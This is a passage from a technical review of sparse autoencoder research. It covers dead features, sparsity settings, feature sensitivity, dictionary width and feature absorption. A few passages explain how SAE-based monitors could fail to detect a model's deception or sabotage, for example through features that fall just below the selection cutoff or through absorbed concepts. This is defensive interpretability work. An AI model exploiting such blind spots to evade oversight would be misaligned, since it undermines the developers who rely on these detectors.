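In a TopK SAE, a feature also has to be among the k largest of n on at least one input. When γ is large, the shifts largely determine the ranking, so roughly the same k features win every time. The bar is then about t_k standard deviations of the shifts, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), and

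P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 5 this gives Φ(2.42 − 0.85) = Φ(1.57), or about 94 percent.

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the features that never get above zero. At γ = 5, about 480 of the 8,192 features are alive at the start. Making the dictionary eight times as wide with the same k would raise the number alive to only about 810.

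A larger sample changes these figures only slightly. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 1 million inputs raises C from 3.72 to 4.75, which at γ = 5 lowers the predicted share of features dead by ReLU from 23 to 17 percent. If the measured share of dead features keeps falling steeply as the sample grows, many of the features counted as dead are probably just rarely active.

Simon and colleagues checked the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features at initialization was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. These correlations show only that γ puts the layers in roughly the right order, but the predicted values are often close too. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98 percent of their features dead.

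The ReLU formula predicts too many dead features when the signal has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to keep alive features that the formula counts as dead. Before measuring γ, Simon and colleagues rescale every token to the same norm, because a mixture of large and small tokens inflates σ and hides the offset.

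This account matters less for language models than these numbers suggest. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, although these were small models such as GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT. The value of γ also cannot explain why the share of dead features in Anthropic's three SAEs rose from 2 to 65 percent. All three were trained on the same layer, so γ was the same, and the ReLU formula does not depend on width. Most of the additional dead features must have died during training, or been silent early on and never recovered.

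### Why some dead features recover and others do not

Features that lost the TopK competition revive fairly quickly during training, taking about 200,000 steps in Simon and colleagues' synthetic experiments with γ = 20. The features that win at first fire on every input and learn to reconstruct the mean. Their values then fall, so others can enter the top k. But the same fall pushes some features below zero, where ReLU kills them. These deaths cancelled about half of the revivals at γ = 20 and nearly all of them at γ = 30.

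A feature whose pre-activation is always negative can become active only after the shared bias learns the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these features never became active. Even a trainable bias learns slowly. The effect of a small change in an encoder weight is proportional to the size of the input, while a change in the bias has the same effect whatever the input. The live features therefore learn the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. With γ at 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

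Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 started with the same γ and the same share of dead features, but AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as large. After the same amount of training, 98 percent of features were still dead in AlphaFold3's SAE, compared with 83 percent in ESM3's.

### Remedies during training

The oldest remedy for dead features is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used. At intervals during training, it gives these features new weights based on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. It can work well on language models. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, and few features were dead at the end.

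Ghost gradients give dead features an artificial training signal, based on a reconstruction computed from those features alone. In Simon and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, they somewhat reduced feature death caused by a strong sparsity penalty, but not feature death caused by an offset. This is probably because the signal shrinks exponentially as the pre-activation becomes more negative, so features furthest below the activation threshold get almost none.

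The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, AuxK, trains dead features to reconstruct the SAE's error, x − x̂. On each token, it uses the dead features with the largest pre-activations, typically 512. The loss has a weight of about 1/32 and adds roughly 10 percent to training compute. AuxK and a second change, starting each encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column, account for most of the reduction in dead features from 90 percent.

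AuxK works less well when SAEs are very sparse or offsets are large. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied it to TopK SAEs on a weather-forecasting model. The SAEs with a lower k took much longer to lose their dead features, especially when they were wide, and some never lost all of them. On layer 24 of ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead features from about 75 to 25 percent, where it stayed. AuxK also applies a ReLU, so a feature with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly keeps features' pre-activations from falling below zero while other features revive, and does not make the bias learn faster.

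### Remedies before training

Mean-centering sets the shared bias to the average activation at the start of training, which removes the constant offset that the bias would otherwise have to learn. On layer 24 of ESM3, the share of dead features then started near zero and stayed there. Bricken and colleagues had already used mean-centering in 2023, but later Anthropic recipes left it out, and nobody had explained when it was needed.

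The share of features that are dead at initialization depends on which average is used to center the activations. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, 55 percent of features were dead without centering. Centering on the arithmetic mean, which a few tokens with extreme norms distort, raised this to 89 percent. Centering on the geometric median, which outliers affect much less, lowered it to zero.

Centering alone does not prevent dead features when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99 percent of the variance. TopK selects features aligned with those directions on almost every input, and 73 percent of features were still dead at initialization after centering. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, reduced that figure to zero. It also changes what the SAE learns, because errors in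 directions that had little variance now count as much as errors in the dominant ones. That could help the SAE learn concepts that the model represents faintly, but it could also make the SAE use features to represent noise.

Anthropic later adopted another initialization, described in its Transformer Circuits Thread, in which roughly 10,000 features fire on each input at the start of training. The researchers think this is important for avoiding dead features.

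Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain the encoder throughout training. They noticed that in ordinary SAEs the inner product of a feature's encoder row e and decoder column d tends to be either near 1 or near 0. Features near 0 were harder to interpret and less likely to reappear in another SAE. Aligned training makes the inner product exactly 1 for every feature. It trains a free vector a and computes the encoder row from it:

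e = a + ((1 − a·d)/‖d‖²) d

Multiplying both sides by d gives e·d = 1, whatever a is. Adding s times d to an activation therefore raises the feature's pre-activation by exactly s. When e·d is near zero, what makes the feature fire has little to do with what it adds to the reconstruction. Its firing then often increases the error, and training pushes it towards never firing. The constraint probably helps by preventing this.

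In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, about 20 percent of features were dead. Aligned SAEs of the same size had almost none and reconstructed better. Brzozowski and Chung saw similar reductions in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,000 features, and after 500 million training tokens. Making the encoder an exact copy of the decoder also reduced dead features, but it made reconstruction worse. Aligned dictionaries were also more similar across seeds, but the measure is easier to satisfy than one-to-one matching because several features can share the same nearest match.

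The constraint e·d = 1 does not guarantee that a feature will fire. A large negative bias can still keep it from firing, and so can an offset, because the constraint does not limit e·μ. Brzozowski and Chung tested only two fairly small language models, so it is unclear how well the method works when offsets are large.

### What a low dead rate means

A low dead rate means that the SAE uses most of its capacity, but its features can still be wrong. The clearest evidence is the centered SAE on ModernBERT, which had no dead features before training, when its weights were still random. In the French medical example, the diagonal feature is also alive, and it makes the medicine feature miss some medical texts.

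A change in training can lower the share of dead features while making the features worse. Rescaling each activation to a standard size reduced that share on layer 24 of ESM3 from about 75 to 20 percent, but the SAE recovered fewer known biological concepts. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, centered JumpReLU SAEs had no dead features, but only because more than 640 features fired on each input instead of the intended 64.

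Reviving features can still greatly increase the number of concepts a dictionary covers. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts were detected well by at least one feature in an ESM3 dictionary. A centered SAE with 2,048 features covered 100, while an uncentered one with 8,192 covered only 73. A large number of dead features therefore weakens a claim that a concept is absent, since fewer features were available to represent it. Dead features matter much less for a detector built on one live feature, because a developer can test that detector directly.

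A high dead rate can also make other scores look better than they should. In *SAEBench* (December 2024), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs showed less feature absorption than other types. They then retrained these SAEs with Anthropic's newer recipe and reported in March 2025 that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. After some inspection, they attributed the earlier result to a high share of dead features.

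The absorption test makes this plausible. It looks for words where a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) correctly identifies the first letter but the SAE's main features for that letter do not activate. It counts a case as absorption only if another active feature accounts for at least 40 percent of the probe's signal. A dead feature can never be that other feature, so an SAE with few live features for specific words can get a good absorption score even if its first-letter features are no more reliable. But the new recipe also changed other things, so the comparison does not prove that dead features were the cause.

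Ghosh and colleagues found lower absorption after short training runs, which could have a similar explanation if those runs also left more features dead. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the shares of dead and duplicate features together with the agreement between seeds. Readers also need the sample size and the cut-off to compare the share of dead features across dictionaries.

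## The sparsity setting: how many features should be active at once

An SAE uses only a few of its features on each token, and L0 is the average number it uses. A low L0 gives a list short enough to read, while a high L0 gives a better reconstruction. Two papers found that L0 also affects how far anyone can trust the features, but their results seem to conflict. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) concludes that most SAEs in common use activate too few features, which gives the features wrong directions. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that activating more features makes the less common ones unreliable when somebody rewords a text.

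### How a low L0 mixes concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with synthetic activations built from five perpendicular true features. Each feature occurred on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of features active at once, was 2. One feature, A, tended to occur with each of the other four.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts exactly. A second SAE started at the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8. A fractional L0 is possible because BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch. Training moved this SAE away from the correct solution, and its features for the four concepts other than A each picked up some of A's direction. They picked up a negative amount of A when A tended to be absent where the others were present, and none when A was uncorrelated with the others.

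The French and medical example shows why mixing lowers the error. Suppose the dictionary holds only the two correct features, without the diagonal one, and the SAE may use one of them per text. French occurs alone in 30 percent of texts and together with medicine in 10 percent, always at strength 1. On a French medical text the SAE has to leave one concept out, for a squared error of 1, so these texts add 0.1 to the average error. Now tilt the French feature towards medicine by an angle θ. The average error becomes

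0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the new error on French texts without medicine, and the second is the error that remains on French medical texts. For small θ, the first term grows with θ² while the second falls in proportion to θ, so a slight tilt always lowers the average error. The best angle is about 17 degrees, where the average error is 0.070 instead of 0.100.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, in this two-feature case, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if the features ever occur together. Their proof covers SAEs without bias vectors. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, probably because a bias can supply the average of whatever the SAE leaves out.

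They regard this as a form of feature hedging, in which an SAE mixes correlated concepts into the same feature because it has too few features in its dictionary or, as here, too few that may be active at once. Unlike the French feature in the earlier absorption example, which kept its correct direction, a hedged feature is wrong on every text. A fairly weak correlation is enough to cause hedging.

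Negative mixing may be widespread in language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. In the paper's example, a feature for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter. If a deception feature contained a negative amount of computer code, because web text seldom combines the two, it would give too low a reading for deception inside code, which is where someone monitoring a coding agent would need it.

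### Why the usual comparison favours the wrong dictionary

The larger synthetic experiment had 50 true features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every feature was wrong, and the features for the most frequent concepts were the worst.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 nevertheless had a mean squared error of 2.73. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the correct dictionary to the same five features per input, its error was 4.88.

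Researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with the lower curve. On such a plot, a training method that found exactly the true features would look worse than its rivals at every L0 below the true one. Even an SAE with an L0 of 1, whose features barely resembled the true ones, beat the correct dictionary on reconstruction. In their *SynthSAEBench* experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time, reconstructed best, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best features.

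Raising L0 late in training does not fully repair the damage from starting too low. In the 50-feature experiment, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones. If language models behave the same way, starting with an L0 that is too high is safer than starting with one that is too low.

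### Estimating the right L0 for a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of all pairs of features:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If two features for perpendicular concepts each contain 0.3 of A, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.08, and each one's cosine with A's own feature rises to 0.29. More mixing should therefore raise c_dec. In the synthetic data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and lowest near the true L0 when the true features overlapped slightly.

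As a related check, they project training activations onto the decoder directions and plot the distribution of the results. A feature for a single concept should give values near zero on most inputs, while features that mix concepts spread the values out on both sides of zero.

To find the right L0 for real models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on 500 million tokens, using layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The best L0 for sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can classify labelled concepts, was also around 200. On layer 12 of Gemma, with a billion training tokens, c_dec was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

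Many SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, have an L0 below 100, including some for large models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from this that most SAEs are too sparse, although they describe their search of the site as cursory.

The evidence that an L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for any exact value. On layer 5 of Gemma, c_dec barely changes over a wide range of L0 values above 200, and that range includes its minimum. The researchers recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out bad settings. Its agreement with probing adds some support, but both measures are indirect, and the probing tasks cover only concepts for which somebody has labelled data.

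The right L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. When an SAE had only 25 features for the 50 synthetic concepts, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because the SAE had fewer concepts to represent. The figure of 200 therefore applies to dictionaries of about 32,768 features on these models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports much lower values for SAEs with 1,024 features on embeddings from the image model CLIP. On bird photographs, features matched human-annotated concepts best at k = 16 or 32, and much less well at higher k.

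Any single L0 may also be wrong for some features. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, most decoder projections were closer to zero than at 200, but a second group of large projections appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some features and still too low for others. JumpReLU sets a separate threshold for each feature, which may be why it did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

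Others let the data determine the number. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns a different k for each input. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes an SAE without a fixed k that used 24 features per image on average. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs retrained with k = 24 mostly did better than those with k = 32. The dynamic-attention SAE was trained only to reconstruct its input, however, so its estimate could have the same bias as the reconstruction plots.

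### Feature sensitivity

A feature with the right direction can still fail to fire when it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this by collecting 15 texts that activate a feature and having a language model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

In an SAE with a million features on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 features had automatic descriptions that scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79 percent of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent for held-back real examples. This means that most of these new texts were good examples that the features had missed. Someone who checked only the texts that activate these features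 would not have noticed the misses.

Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of k, using three seeds for each. The table gives averages over the three widths for what they call rare features. A text is near the cutoff if the last feature selected and the first one rejected have scores less than 0.01 apart.

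| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as sensitivity fell. At the largest width, the error dropped from 1.35 at k = 32 to 0.89 at k = 128.

### The selection cutoff and the active margin

Suppose a TopK SAE has k = 3 and the four highest encoder scores on a text are 6.0, 4.1, 2.05 and 1.98. The third feature is active, but its active margin, the distance to the highest rejected score, is only 0.07. If a paraphrase lowers its score by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the feature drops to fourth place and its output falls from 2.05 to zero, even though the evidence for the concept has hardly changed.

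The margin is a useful warning sign because a developer can compute it from the original text alone. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.728 for using the margin to predict which features drop out. This is the probability that a randomly chosen feature that drops out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stays, and guessing would give 0.5. At six other layers of GPT-2, the AUROC was between 0.747 and 0.850.

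They also sorted active features into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6 percent in the group farthest away. These groups would imply an AUROC of about 0.9, so the 0.728 probably comes from a different selection of cases. The pattern was the same in a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-9B, where 62 percent of features dropped out nearest the threshold and 1.5 percent farthest from it.

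Their repair adds a term to the training loss. The term penalises the SAE if the features active on a text do not score clearly higher on its paraphrase than the eight features just below the cutoff. On 856 texts not used to choose the settings, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction was almost unchanged.

Much of this gain may come from features firing more readily on any text. In a separate comparison, the repair raised the share of rare features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase from 69.0 to 75.5 percent. The share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45.2 to 50.7 percent. A detector built on such features would miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. The repair also had little effect on other models, with a gain of 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

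### The cutoff during interventions

Rewording a text is only one way to push features across the cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies how setting one feature to zero affects the features in the next layer's SAE. An attribution graph predicts this effect by estimating how much each feature's score will change. The standard version assumes that the same features stay active.

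That assumption usually fails in TopK SAEs. In five public pairs of SAEs on small Pythia models, removing one feature changed the next layer's active set in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the total squared change in feature values. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, such features accounted for only 5 percent, because a ReLU feature starts from zero and grows gradually.

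Li therefore proposes a margin graph, which applies the predicted score changes and then selects the top k again. On one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in predicted feature values from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

The margin graph predicted the language model's behavior less accurately than the standard graph did. In a test of subject-verb agreement, the error was 0.285 when Li wrote the margin graph's values back into the model, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features that switch on and off imply a larger change in the activation than actually occurs, and an opposite change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. A researcher who sees several features switch on after an intervention may therefore be seeing mostly a change in how the SAE describes the model.

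These SAEs had k = 16 or 32, so a low k does not remove the problem. Li also links the cutoff to disagreement between seeds. A graph translated from one seed's features into another's loses much of its content if only the second seed's active features are counted. Adding back the tenth of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73 percent of that loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 percent.

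### Weighing the two results

The two main papers measure different kinds of failure, and an SAE can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test whether a feature points in the right direction, while Huang and colleagues test whether it stays among the active features.

Part of the fall in sensitivity probably comes from counting weaker activations. An SAE with k = 128 includes features ranked 33rd to 128th, which an SAE with k = 32 would leave out. These features drop out most often, while the strongest activations at k = 128 are quite stable. In the eight groups described above, features with an average rank of 10 dropped out in 0.6 percent of cases, those with an average rank of 26 in 8 percent, and those with an average rank of 120 in 94 percent.

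This may also explain why Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend. Across 29 JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, those with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity, even after correcting for how often features fire. Ten of the 15 examples for each feature were its strongest activations. A higher L0 lowers the activation threshold, which makes it easier for a text similar to a strong example to activate the feature. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

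The experiment on GPT-2 has other limits:

- The SAEs had a budget of 10 million tokens, compared with at least 500 million for the language-model SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong*. At most 20,000 steps of 256 activations means that they processed only about 5 million. Ghosh and colleagues found that few features have settled by then. Sensitivity was also still changing with training, from 0.748 at 1 million tokens to 0.585 at 10 million for the widest SAE with k = 128.
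- The rare features fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations, or at least once in 200. About three quarters of the live features in the widest SAE fire less often, and the averages exclude them. The results say little about a feature for behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens.
- The SAEs trained on single tokens, but the sensitivity test used the average activation over a whole text. A feature with a value of 6 on one token out of 30 contributes only 0.2 to that average, so the test may place features near the cutoff that are far above it on the token itself.
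- The effect of k may depend on width. Huang and colleagues separately report 0.585 for width 12,288 and k = 128 on the same texts. If that figure also holds in the main experiment, the average of 0.570 for this width implies about 0.56 for the two lower values of k, and raising k did no harm there.

It is also possible that k = 128 is too high for GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions compared with 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. In that case the two papers would agree. The c_dec values for the GPT-2 SAEs would help settle this, but nobody has reported them.

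For a detector built on one named feature, a low L0 is probably the more serious error. A developer can avoid the cutoff without retraining by reading the feature's encoder score directly, though neither paper tested this. In the example above, that score falls only from 2.05 to 1.95. But if the feature's direction mixes several concepts, the score is wrong as well, and the developer would have to train a new SAE. A higher L0 also has a drawback, since Paulo and Belrose found that a larger k lowers the agreement between seeds.

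The cutoff matters more when people rely on the list of active features, for example when they infer that a model is not deceiving anyone because no deception feature is active. The dictionary may contain a deception feature that points in the right direction but scored just below the cutoff. Before drawing that inference, a developer should at least check the scores of the relevant inactive features and repeat the test on paraphrases.

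## Dictionary width, feature splitting and missed concepts

A wider dictionary can have features for concepts that a narrower one missed, and it can draw finer distinctions among concepts that the narrower one covered. Extra width also gives an SAE more ways to lower its loss without finding anything new, and some of these damage general features that worked well in a smaller dictionary.

### One feature becomes several

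Bricken and colleagues gave the first account of feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace one broad feature as the dictionary gets wider. Their main example is base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on all such text. The one with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, one base64 feature fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. The language model evidently distinguishes between kinds of base64, which nobody had thought to look for.

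"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that an SAE of unlimited width would return some ideal set of features. Many of these would form clusters that point in similar directions, and a smaller dictionary would cover each cluster with fewer, less specific features. If so, the choice of width matters fairly little, because a narrow dictionary summarizes a wide one. But even in the paper's small model, the features did not form a simple tree, because features at one width could both split and merge to form the features at the next.

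Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet showed both feature splitting and new concepts as dictionary width increased. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the SAE with 1 million features, two related ones at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest SAE.

### How common a concept must be to get its own feature

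To see which concepts get features, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave each name to the model, looked at the five most active features, and had a person judge whether any feature's automatic description singled out that concept.

How often a name occurred in the training data largely predicted whether it had its own feature. In an SAE with N live features, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if it occurred slightly less than once in N tokens. For the largest SAE, with 12 million live features, the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves for the three SAEs nearly overlapped.

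By this rule, a dictionary with 16,384 live features, a common size in research, would usually lack a feature for any concept that occurs much less often than once in 16,000 tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features. If the training data must include each concept a fixed number of times, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute grows with the number of features times the amount of data, so a thousand times as many features would take about a million times the compute.

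A rare kind of misbehaviour may therefore have no feature of its own, even if the language model represents it well. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them. The reconstruction may still contain the missing information, because several broader features can specify a concept together. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. Sabotage of a test suite might similarly appear as a feature for software tests together with one for concealment. Each would also fire on plenty of innocent text, and an auditor searching for a "sabotage" feature would not find one.

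The rule comes from single-word names, which the researchers counted with a text search, and it may not apply to behaviours that have no fixed wording. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in the language model's training data matters, because the two were very similar in the experiment. If the SAE's data matters, a developer could lower the threshold for a particular misbehaviour by adding examples of it to that data, but this would help much less if the language model's data is what matters.

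### Width spent on curved families

The frequency rule assumes that an SAE uses its extra features on new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask when it would do something else. They treat training as a problem of allocation. Concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ, the SAE gives it nᵢ features, and training minimises

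total loss = sum of pᵢ · L(nᵢ)

where L(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on that concept. If every concept is a single direction, one feature is enough for each, and an SAE of width N covers the N most frequent concepts. This agrees with the results on Claude.

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on a circle or another curved shape. An SAE can cover a circle with four features, or with 24 that each fire on a short arc, and in Michaud and colleagues' experiments the loss kept falling slightly as they added more. If the circle represents something common, adding another feature to it can reduce the loss more than adding a first feature for something rare.

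Suppose that frequencies fall with rank as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each concept falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that get any feature grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as wide covers only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where just one very common concept was curved, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

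Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste width like this, but most of their evidence suggests the waste is small. SAEs trained on points from hollow spheres could use more than 10,000 features before the loss stopped falling. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be weak or strong, the gains ended at about two features per dimension. Heavy tiling of a curve would also produce many features with a nearly identical neighbour, and Gemma Scope had fairly few.

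They also estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from slopes of −0.57 to −0.74 in the firing rates of Gemma Scope features. Their formula sets the slope equal to −(1+α), though, which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. But firing rates are only a rough guide to how often the underlying concepts occur, and the theory predicts the worst waste at very large widths.

### Whether any width gives basic units

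*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough SAE would find the model's basic units. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, the researchers moved features between SAEs of different widths, a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. If adding a feature from a larger SAE improves a smaller SAE's reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing information. If it makes reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Cosine similarity predicted the outcome fairly well. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction. The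 researchers called these novel features and the rest reconstruction features.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Random differences between training runs probably explain few of the novel features, because 94 percent of features had a match above 0.7 between SAEs of the same width. (That test is looser than one-to-one matching.)

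Leask and colleagues then turned each of several SAEs into the next larger one, step by step, from width 768 to 12,288. Adding the novel features improved reconstruction and raised L0. Replacing the smaller SAE's features with the corresponding reconstruction features lowered L0. According to the paper's main text, this replacement also improved reconstruction on average, but according to an appendix, it generally made reconstruction worse. The clearer benefit of reconstruction features is therefore that they express much the same information with fewer features active at a time.

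Some reconstruction features resembled several features of the smaller SAE, which does not fit the idea that broad features simply divide. Suppose a small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE has more features and a lower L0, but its features are less basic.

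To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE described each of 49,152 GPT-2 features using about four of its own 2,304 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five in 73 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled features that an ordinary SAE of width 3,072 had learned directly from GPT-2's activations.

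The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving nearly half unexplained. The language model could still use an Einstein direction as a single unit, even if that direction shares components with "scientist" and "German". The meta-SAE, like other SAEs, is also trained to find sparse descriptions. But the results give good reason to doubt that training ever wider SAEs will eventually produce the right list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

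### How a general feature goes silent

Feature absorption is the most worrying effect of width for someone who wants a detector. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using a task with unambiguous answers, naming the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few solved examples and then a new word, such as "dog", and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter they trained a linear probe on these activations and looked for the SAE feature closest to the probe's direction.

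In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looked like a feature for "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the language model could spell it. Feature 1085 fired instead. Its examples were all variants of the word "short", so it would naturally be labeled as a feature for that word, with no reference to spelling.

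The more specific feature 1085 nevertheless carried the information about the letter for this word, in place of the general feature. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Setting feature 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer S, but had almost no effect when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe.

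Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give an example of a wider dictionary making a good feature worse in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of several widths on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired consistently on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

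### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption especially helps an SAE lower its training loss when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, but so do many other words. In a safety example, suppose 250 of 1,000 texts are deceptive, and 50 of those 250 are phishing emails, which are always deceptive. Deception and phishing have perpendicular directions of length one, and a phishing email's activation is the sum of the two. The SAE has two features with which to represent them.

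| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Second feature's direction | phishing | deception + phishing |
| Active on the 50 phishing emails | both features | second feature only |
| Active on the 200 other deceptive texts | deception feature | deception feature |
| Total activations | 2 × 50 + 200 = 300 | 50 + 200 = 250 |
| Deceptive texts that the deception feature misses | 0 | 50 |

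Both dictionaries reconstruct every text exactly. Absorption reduces the number of activations by a sixth, but the deception feature then misses a fifth of all deceptive texts. The combined feature replaces the phishing feature, so it doesn't need an extra place in the dictionary as the one in the French medical example did.

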